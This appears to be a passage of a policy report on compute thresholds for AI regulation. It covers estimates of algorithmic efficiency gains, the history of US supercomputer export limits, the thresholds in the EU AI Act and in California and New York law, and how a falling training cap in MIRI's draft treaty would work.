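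That assumption may be too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Their estimates of that advantage differ, with 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If such results are correct, scale explains even more of the historical record than Gundlach and colleagues claim.

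The table gives the main estimates and how long each would take to bring a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | experiments at 10^19 FLOP, pre-training | 1.57× | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated, pre-training | 2.1× | 6 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | joint model of loss, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) | 4 years |
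| Ho and colleagues | joint model of benchmark scores | 6× (1–50×) | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | judgement from the literature | 10× (2–50×) | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | lines at fixed scores, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | lines at fixed scores, 2023–2025 | about 60× | 1.1 years |

### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

Every estimate here except Patel and Han's either comes from a period when the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year or is meant to reproduce that period's record. A cap that everyone obeyed would end that growth, so the compute needed for a given capability might no longer fall at the past rate.

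On the earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or roughly 3.5× a year. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates from these figures that it would have risen only 155-fold, or roughly 1.9× a year, if developers had been unable to train with more than 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. Without another change of that size, the rate under such a cap would have dropped much further.

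An extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why progress might even stop. In the usual formula for effective compute, efficiency *A* multiplies training compute *T*, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while *A* is below *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, capability stays at T² unless the developer can increase *T*. A compute cap would therefore erode only until *A* reached *T*. The paper doesn't suggest that the world works this way, and the gains Patel and Han found at a fixed 10^19 FLOP are evidence that better methods still help when compute stays the same. The real relationship probably lies somewhere between the two models.

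Distillation gives a second reason to expect slower erosion. Under a universal cap, there would be no new models above the limit to distill from, which would remove one cause of the fast catch-up that Scher measured. This would take time, because models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP already exist, and their developers could keep distilling from them unless the agreement also restricted that. Anyone can keep copies of the ones with published weights.

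Neither effect does much to keep a trigger meaningful. The EU AI Act lets companies train above 10^25 FLOP, so they keep finding techniques that work at large scale and producing stronger teacher models, and smaller developers can use both. The same is true of a cap that binds only some countries, because others can still train larger models. Historical rates, including the high catch-up rates, are therefore a better guide to how quickly a trigger loses its meaning than to how long a universal cap would last.

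The argument affects what an agreement needs besides a compute cap. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues assumes that the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, and it proposes restricting AI research as well as training. Forethought thinks scale-dependence weakens the case for those restrictions, since a hard cap would do more on its own. It is less hopeful about plans to let training runs keep growing while governments slow algorithmic progress. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. The extra compute would make scale-dependent techniques easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it.

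Past experience gives only limited support for a cap. The 10^18 FLOP in Forethought's calculation is a millionth of the proposed limit. A developer with 10^24 FLOP can already use most of the techniques that proved useful as runs grew larger, and could keep using them under a cap. A cap would also redirect research. Companies now prize techniques that work in their largest runs, but if those runs were illegal, their researchers would have good reason to look for ways of getting more out of 10^24 FLOP.

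### Better data as a counter-argument

The case for slow erosion is weaker if better data, rather than architecture, has driven most progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it has, though he thought changes to architectures and optimizers had begun to matter more by the time he wrote. Ho finds the argument largely persuasive. He observes that models improved considerably over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to techniques that need larger runs.

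Developers can improve data without a large training run by filtering web pages, paying specialists to write worked examples, or building practice tasks for reinforcement learning. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year supplying such material, with job listings for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or draft realistic securities filings. It also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. It attributes the short lag to competitors being able to extract data from a model by querying it, but not its developer's training tricks.

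Some data improvements may help small training runs more than large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study Forethought mentions, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han expect something similar. If this is right, a compute cap would keep developers at a scale where filtering still helps.

Patel and Han's results also suggest a limit to this. Better data alone gave 1.51× a year, only half the yearly factor in the 2024 study, and most of their text collections were different selections from the same web archive. Developers can keep selecting from it more carefully, but the gains will eventually run out. Synthetic data might provide further gains, but when it comes from a stronger model, a cap restricts the supply of teacher models, as it does for distillation.

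Reinforcement learning and expert data are the larger uncertainty, because Patel and Han tested neither. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI has published the loss of its models before post-training. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply in later models. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during that time and tested them on a small amount of text. Still, it suggests that most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. An estimate based on pre-training loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

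How well reinforcement learning works may depend on scale. Forethought cites work in which it levels off much lower on small models than on large ones, but knows of no study that measures the gain at different amounts of compute. Reinforcement learning worked well on DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may also be large enough. It is unknown how quickly post-training would keep improving models kept at that size. Epoch AI lists the pace of post-training progress among the main open problems, and says that companies publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend.

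## How have governments updated computing thresholds written into law?

Even on the lower estimates, governments must revise a compute threshold periodically to keep catching the same capability, and the old number applies until they do. Since the early 1990s, the United States has restricted exports of powerful computers based on their speed, and it has repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary machines kept overtaking it. Laws on AI training are much newer. New York has already rewritten its definition of a covered model, but no government appears to have changed the compute figure in one of these laws.

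### Export limits on fast computers

High-performance computers can help simulate nuclear explosions, design weapons and manage a battlefield, so the US government requires a licence to send the fastest ones to certain countries. In the 1990s it rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas AI laws use the total number of operations in a training run. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the licensing limit back to 195 MTOPS in 1992.

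Within five years many personal computers were faster than that. The Clinton administration redefined a supercomputer in February 1994 as a machine above 1,500 MTOPS, and new chips soon exceeded that figure too. In 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies could buy any computer without a licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically forbidden. For a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

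The table gives the main steps. From 1996 on, the figures are for the group that includes China and Russia.

| Year | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers from early 2000) |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) |
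| 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit doubled about once a year on average. Officials raised it without claiming that a 7,000-MTOPS computer had become harmless. In 1997 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) told Congress that designers had used computers far below 2,000 MTOPS to create some of the most sophisticated American weapons. To keep such computers from foreign weapon designers, the government would have had to restrict ordinary retail PCs, which factories in Taiwan, Korea and China made by the thousand.

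The bureau therefore looked for the lowest speed at which controls could still work, which it put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and 7,000 in 1997. It testified that it could not "control the uncontrollable." One company was planning 2,000-MTOPS laptops within a year, and the bureau expected video-game machines to follow.

The export limit had to rise because fast hardware spread, but a limit meant to track a fixed level of AI capability would have to fall, because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Cheaper hardware makes lowering the limit harder, since a lower limit covers training runs that more people can afford.

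### Did the limit rise too far?

The government may sometimes have raised the export limit faster than the market required. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, examined the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had justified the increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. The auditors contacted the ten companies the administration had named and found that only one was making such a server.

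An industry group's letter had prompted the increase. Commerce officials told GAO they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had already made its case informally. The law also required the President to assess the military uses of computers between the old and new limits, and the effect on national security. GAO found little analysis of those uses and no adequate assessment of the security effect. It added that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves.

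Supporters of the increase had a better argument in clustering, the practice of linking many small computers to work as one. GAO had itself reported, when the limit stood at 28,000 MTOPS, that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from machines that needed no licence. The State Department thought these clusters made the limit ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Both could be right, depending on the task, because some calculations divide easily among separate machines and others need constant communication between them.

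Keeping an old limit also had drawbacks. A Commerce official testified in January 2002 that inspectors were about 700 visits behind in checking how foreign buyers used American computers. The backlog included machines that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

### A new unit

By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the measure had become misleading. It counted the short, low-precision operations that cheap chips perform to handle sound and video, which could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also tended to understate the power of vector supercomputers, which are specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were the computers the government most wanted to control.

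The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. (The bureau is the former BXA under a new name.) The calculation starts with a computer's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed

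The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A vector machine reached the new limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector machine reached it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of the difference between the two kinds of machine across a range of applications. It had also considered counting processors or measuring how fast data moved through the system, but found these alternatives hard to define or found that they required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

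The new formula identified the machines of concern more accurately, but hardware kept improving, and by 2023 the limit was 93 times the 2006 figure.

While rewriting the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security also found numbers that nobody had updated. A section on licence processing still used 500 MTOPS, which officials had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. An anti-terrorism control started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386, a personal-computer chip from the 1980s. The bureau kept that control and converted the figure to the new unit.

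### Waiting for Congress and for other countries

Congress used a defence act for 1998 to make the export limit slower to change. The relevant section, reproduced in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. Any of several departments could then insist on a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting about six months.

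The delay soon became a problem. According to the Federal Register (1999), the government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS at once that summer. The notification level and the military limit had to stay at 2,000 until the waiting period ended, when both would rise to 6,500. On 1 February 2000, as the wait was ending, the administration announced that the notification level would have to rise again, to 12,500. This second increase took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the administration told Congress of further changes.

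At a U.S. Senate hearing on a proposal to shorten the wait before a new notification level took effect, the chair said that computer exporters supported it but national security officials had serious concerns. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that President Bill Clinton reported a new level of 85,000 MTOPS on 19 January 2001 and that it took effect 60 days later, on 20 March. Clinton wanted to end these controls because he thought no meaningful standard remained, but the statute required him to keep them. In 2003, the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

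Since then, agreement with other countries has usually taken longer than the wait in Congress. The United States coordinates its limit through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that agree on which sensitive goods to control. The group agreed to raise the computer limit in December 2009, but the President's justification did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit from 8 to 12.5 weighted teraflops nine months after the group agreed to the change.

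The increase from 29 to 70 took fifteen months, from December 2021 to March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that the member governments chose 70 to leave room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications because the higher limit kept pace with the technology.

A similar delay would matter more for an AI threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls about fourfold in fifteen months, or about 18-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year.

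### The revoked US order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the first US compute threshold for AI at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training. Companies had to tell the government about plans to develop a model above the threshold and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Lennart Heim's April 2024 article *(Training) Compute Thresholds* reported that one model appeared to have crossed the biological threshold and that no publicly known model had reached the general one.

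The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the two figures applied until the Secretary did so. The Secretary could therefore have changed the figures without a vote in Congress. A later president could also cancel the order without a vote, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025, before any revision of the figures had taken effect.

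### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Heim notes that the word "presumed" means compute alone doesn't settle whether a model poses a systemic risk. He also thinks the Act should have said "operations", as the American order did, rather than "floating-point operations". Most AI training uses floating-point numbers today, but that could change, and the EU wording doesn't mention integer arithmetic.

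The European Commission must amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which changes part of a law without reopening the whole of it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. This is slower than the 60 days Congress allows itself for the computer limit, but much faster than passing a new law.

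Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might require changing the threshold. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A reason to raise it is that more efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold. Heim calls the reference to hardware "somewhat misplaced", because cheaper operations do not change what a given number of them can produce. The Act does not specify which consideration should take priority if both apply.

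The Commission can also affect which models cross the threshold by revising its guidelines on counting compute, which doesn't require a delegated act. For example, if it required developers of distilled models to include some of the teacher model's compute, more models would cross 10^25 without any change to the figure in the Act.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This spares the many firms that do light fine-tuning, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Light-R1's fine-tuning added strong mathematical reasoning to an Alibaba model with only about 10^20 FLOP. Even if the original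 model had taken just 10^23 FLOP to train, the one-third threshold would be more than 300 times the compute Light-R1 used.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, but as of early October 2026 neither the Commission nor that year's amendments to the Act appeared to have done so.

### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The list doesn't mention compute spent on training a separate teacher model.

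All developers above the threshold must publish some information about their models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether and how to update these definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 2027.

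The National Law Review infers from this yearly review that the law's scope will probably change over time. But the department can only advise. The legislature would have to pass an amendment, which the governor could veto, so the law may not be updated every year.

The California Legislature knew that the threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) might miss dangerous models. In the act's opening findings, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that the state may then need more legislation. Falling compute requirements would be expected to lead to such risks.

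### New York's change of definition

New York's RAISE Act has already changed considerably since the state first enacted it, shortly after a White House order meant to curb such state laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

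The distillation provision addressed one of the main ways a developer can match a large model while staying below a compute threshold. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million would have bought roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The law could therefore have covered a distilled model that used about a fourteenth of the compute in the general threshold.

The $100 million test, by contrast, would have raised the effective threshold as compute got cheaper, without anyone amending the law. At the same price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could have trained a model with somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP without being covered. If the price of compute halves every two years, the amount a company could use without being covered would have doubled every two years.

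Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that removed both the cost test and the distillation provision. Cooley notes that the new definition and the $500 million revenue test for large developers both follow California's. Companies now have similar definitions in both states, but New York has lost its only means of covering powerful distilled models below 10^26 operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, so the amendment changed the law's scope before the law applied to anyone.

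New York's amended act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that authority extends to the definition of a covered model, New York could respond to new techniques faster than California. Otherwise the legislature would have to amend the definition itself.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Secretary of Commerce | revoked in January 2025 |
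| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | apparently unchanged |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | legislature, with yearly advice | unchanged; first advice due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | legislature, possibly the new state office | figure unchanged; cost and distillation tests removed |

### Pressure to raise the threshold

Some of the forces that pushed up the computer export limit also apply to AI. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, a 10^26 FLOP run that cost about $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026 and $18 million in 2028. A 10^25 FLOP run would cost less than $2 million by 2028, which many smaller companies could afford.

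Developers have also been spending more. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a licensing system based on aircraft certification, puts the most expensive training run of 2017 at $600,000 and the leading models of 2024 at more than $100 million. It also found that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year.

If developers' training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth about 40 months after. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, in 2023. If every developer's compute had grown at the leaders' pace, those with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have passed that threshold by around the end of 2024, and those with a hundredth by the second half of 2026. These dates are only a rough guide, because many smaller developers cannot raise their spending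 that fast, and some prefer to train small models that are cheap to run.

The 10^26 threshold is at an earlier stage. *Certified Safe* reported in August 2024 that no model had yet reached it. By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably passed it, but it is hard to know exactly how many because companies that once published their training compute now often keep it private. Heim points out that even the figures for well-known models such as GPT-4 are estimates by outsiders.

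As more models cross a fixed compute threshold, regulators have more notifications and test results to review, many for models that are no longer unusual. *Certified Safe* lists this weakness among the main problems for a licensing system, since a compute threshold may fail to filter out safe models. If developers need approval before training, each unnecessary review could delay a harmless product.

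Raising the threshold would reduce that burden, but the models it exempted from oversight would be more capable than those just below the old threshold when lawmakers chose it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would benefit from four years of improvements in methods since 2024. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it would match a model trained with about 7 × 10^27 FLOP using 2024 methods.

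Because California and New York also apply a revenue test, a small company that can afford a 10^26 FLOP run in 2028 will not face the heaviest duties, so legislators have less reason to raise the threshold for its sake. In an analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly described the duty on developers that meet only the compute threshold as a "high-level transparency report". The EU threshold has no revenue test and is ten times lower, so the Commission is likely to face pressure to raise it sooner.

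## What would a threshold that falls over time look like?

To keep developers below a particular capability, a compute limit would have to fall each year by *g*, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability. Several people who want to cap AI training have said the cap should fall over time, but they have said much less about how fast.

### Proposals for a falling cap

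In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms", but he did not say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall.

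*A Narrow Path* (2024), a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also proposes limits that an international authority could lower as algorithms improve.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) proposed hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI models, with security features in the hardware to verify them. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives example figures of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. A system running at the inference limit would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations. The US government would first ask companies to stop any larger run and then set up a licensing system. The agency in charge could lower the limit to account for better algorithms, or raise it if it judged that to be safe.

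Aguirre's limit is a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably passed about a tenth of Aguirre's limit, so the limit would have left developers some room for larger runs.

### Ways of moving the number

The simplest design is a fixed number that a regulator revises. Heim and Koessler note that the EU and the United States both chose this design, and they recommend checking at least every couple of months whether the number needs to change. A regulator can consider any new evidence, but every revision takes time and invites lobbying. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year and the regulator revises the limit once a year, the effective compute available under the limit grows tenfold between revisions. The regulator could lower the limit further in advance, but it would then be too strict for most of the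 year.

A fixed schedule avoids repeated negotiation. The parties agree at the start that the limit will fall by a factor of *s* each year, so developers and inspectors can plan ahead. Choosing *s* is difficult because published estimates of *g* differ widely. If *s* does not equal *g*, the effective compute that the limit allows changes by a factor of (g/s)^t after *t* years. The table shows the result after two years.

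| Limit falls each year by | If g is 3 | If g is 10 | If g is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | on target | 11 times too loose | 400 times too loose |
| 10× | 11 times too strict | on target | 36 times too loose |
| 60× | 400 times too strict | 36 times too strict | on target |

A formula could use measured efficiency gains instead of the guess. It would divide the limit's starting value by the total efficiency gain since the starting date, which amounts to a fixed limit on effective compute. Heim and Koessler find effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain training compute, but much harder to measure. It is always relative to some test of performance, for example "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", and it tracks risk only as well as that test does.

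The parties would therefore have to agree on a test, and their choice would largely determine the limit. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, a measured efficiency gain of 3× a year gives a limit of 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, while a gain of 60× a year gives 2.8 × 10^20. Unlike the yield of an explosion, an efficiency gain has no single true value, since it differs between tests and probably between small and large training runs. Measurements would also lag, because nobody outside a company can measure a technique that the company keeps secret.

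The remaining design defines the threshold relative to the largest current models. Heim and Koessler give two versions, one at the level of the highest-compute model and one ten times lower. This keeps a regulator's attention on the leading developers, but the threshold rises as training runs grow. Suppose it is a tenth of the largest run, the largest run grows fourfold a year, and efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years the threshold is 64 times higher, and a model just below it has about 1,700 times as much effective compute as a model just below the original threshold.

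The EU AI Act may already call for a threshold that moves over time. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler argue that this means the most advanced models at any given time, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the models of that date. On that reading, the European Commission should move the 10^25 FLOP threshold with the frontier, which has so far moved upward.

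A relative definition makes less sense for a cap. If nobody may exceed the largest existing run, training compute stops growing, but capability keeps rising as methods improve. If the cap is a tenth of the previous year's largest run, it falls at least tenfold every year, however fast methods improve.

### Reasons to raise a threshold

A training-compute threshold covers some models only because they might be dangerous. If testing and experience show that models of a certain size are harmless, Heim and Koessler think the threshold should rise so that regulators can concentrate on the others. They expect this to happen if a threshold begins as a precaution.

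A given capability may also become less dangerous. Software companies might use AI to fix security flaws faster than attackers find them, and institutions might get better at dealing with attacks and accidents. Heim and Koessler therefore describe the rate of efficiency gains as the upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. They think changes in society may justify lowering it more slowly, keeping it the same or raising it. But they also acknowledge that malicious actors could become more numerous or more skilled. The same capability would then carry more risk, and the threshold might have to fall faster than efficiency improves. Their upper limit therefore holds only if the world becomes no more vulnerable.

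As training gets cheaper and more efficient, more developers can cross a threshold. This is another reason to raise it, but Heim and Koessler say that raising it means society accepts more risk. They call the effect of better algorithms a "regulatory dilemma" because it is a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

This dilemma mostly applies to triggers, which can become useless if they cover too many models. How many developers want to exceed a cap doesn't affect whether the runs it forbids are dangerous. Better reasons to raise a cap are evidence that larger models are safe and improvements in society's defences.

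### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the regulator design. It sets three numbers:

| Threshold | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | the treaty bans larger training runs |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | the treaty bans larger post-training runs |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | larger runs need advance approval and monitoring |

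The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. The treaty therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training. The limit would have ruled out the first phase of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, which took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but it would allow projects like Light-R1, whose fine-tuning used about a thousandth of the permitted compute.

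For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing before training begins. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

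MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how MIRI chose the treaty's thresholds. It says that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an AI system able to do AI research by itself. The scaling laws that companies use to predict a model's loss are little help, because they assume fixed algorithms and data, and because loss is hard to translate into real abilities. MIRI compares setting the thresholds to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the sensible response is to brake hard.

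The drafters therefore put the cap below the compute used for leading models, which they believed were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. They estimated that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 "very cautious" because it creates a large margin of safety, though it is also the most likely to cover harmless models. Scher and colleagues point to earlier treaties that also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

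MIRI describes both main thresholds as gambles. The cap is a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty takes effect. Inspectors would allow only approved techniques in monitored runs, so new methods should not make those runs more dangerous. The Monitored Threshold is a bet that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that researchers develop illegally afterwards, since nobody inspects runs below it. If the inspections work, illegal research will make the Monitored Threshold unsafe before it makes the cap unsafe.

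The treaty has no schedule for lowering these numbers. The technical body proposes changes, and the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council, can each veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to get some warning of progress in algorithms from monitored runs. That warning would be incomplete, because people using a forbidden technique would have good reason to keep their runs below 10^22 FLOP.

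### How many years until the limit reaches the floor?

A limit cannot keep falling forever. At some point it begins to cover ordinary computing, or runs so small that inspectors cannot find them. If C0 is the starting limit and Cfloor is the lowest workable one, the time available is:

years = log(C0 / Cfloor) / log(g)

The draft treaty suggests 10^22 FLOP as a floor, a level MIRI chose partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. If the cap fell from 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach that floor in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3), and the band of monitored training between them would disappear.

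| Starting limit | Floor | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 10^22 FLOP | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty) | 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty) | 10^20 FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a higher starting limit adds little time. A limit ten times higher adds about two years at 3× a year and about seven months at 60× a year, and it allows much more capable models from the first day.

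Any delay before a treaty takes effect uses up some of this time. MIRI imagined that its agreement would enter into force one to two years after it wrote. To allow only what 10^24 FLOP could achieve at the time of writing, the cap would have to start between 1.1 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP if *g* is 3. If *g* is 10 and the delay is two years, the cap would start at the floor of 10^22 FLOP.

The Monitored Threshold has even less room to fall. It starts at 10^22 FLOP, so any reduction brings it closer to the computing that hobbyists and small research groups do. Lowering it would make monitoring more intrusive, but if it stays where it is, unmonitored runs will become more capable.

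### From FLOP to chips and days

The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. MIRI says such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, meaning that the chips average half their rated speed. That also comes to 989 trillion operations per second for each chip:

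16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 731 days

The figure is correct on those assumptions, which the drafters call "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, the run would take four years. The treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't avoid the limit by using 8-bit arithmetic.

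| Limit | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 32 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 117 days |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.8 hours | 28 hours |

The small cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it would be of little use to someone trying to cheat. MIRI notes that a training run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP offers less protection, since the same cluster could exceed it in two and a half months.

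As the cap falls, the largest permitted cluster, 16 H100s, can reach it sooner. If the cap fell threefold a year, the time needed would drop from two years at the start to 81 days two years later. Keeping the original two-year margin would require shrinking the permitted cluster at the same rate, to about five chips after one year, two after two years and one after two and a half. If the cap fell tenfold a year, the limit would reach one chip in just over 14 months. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

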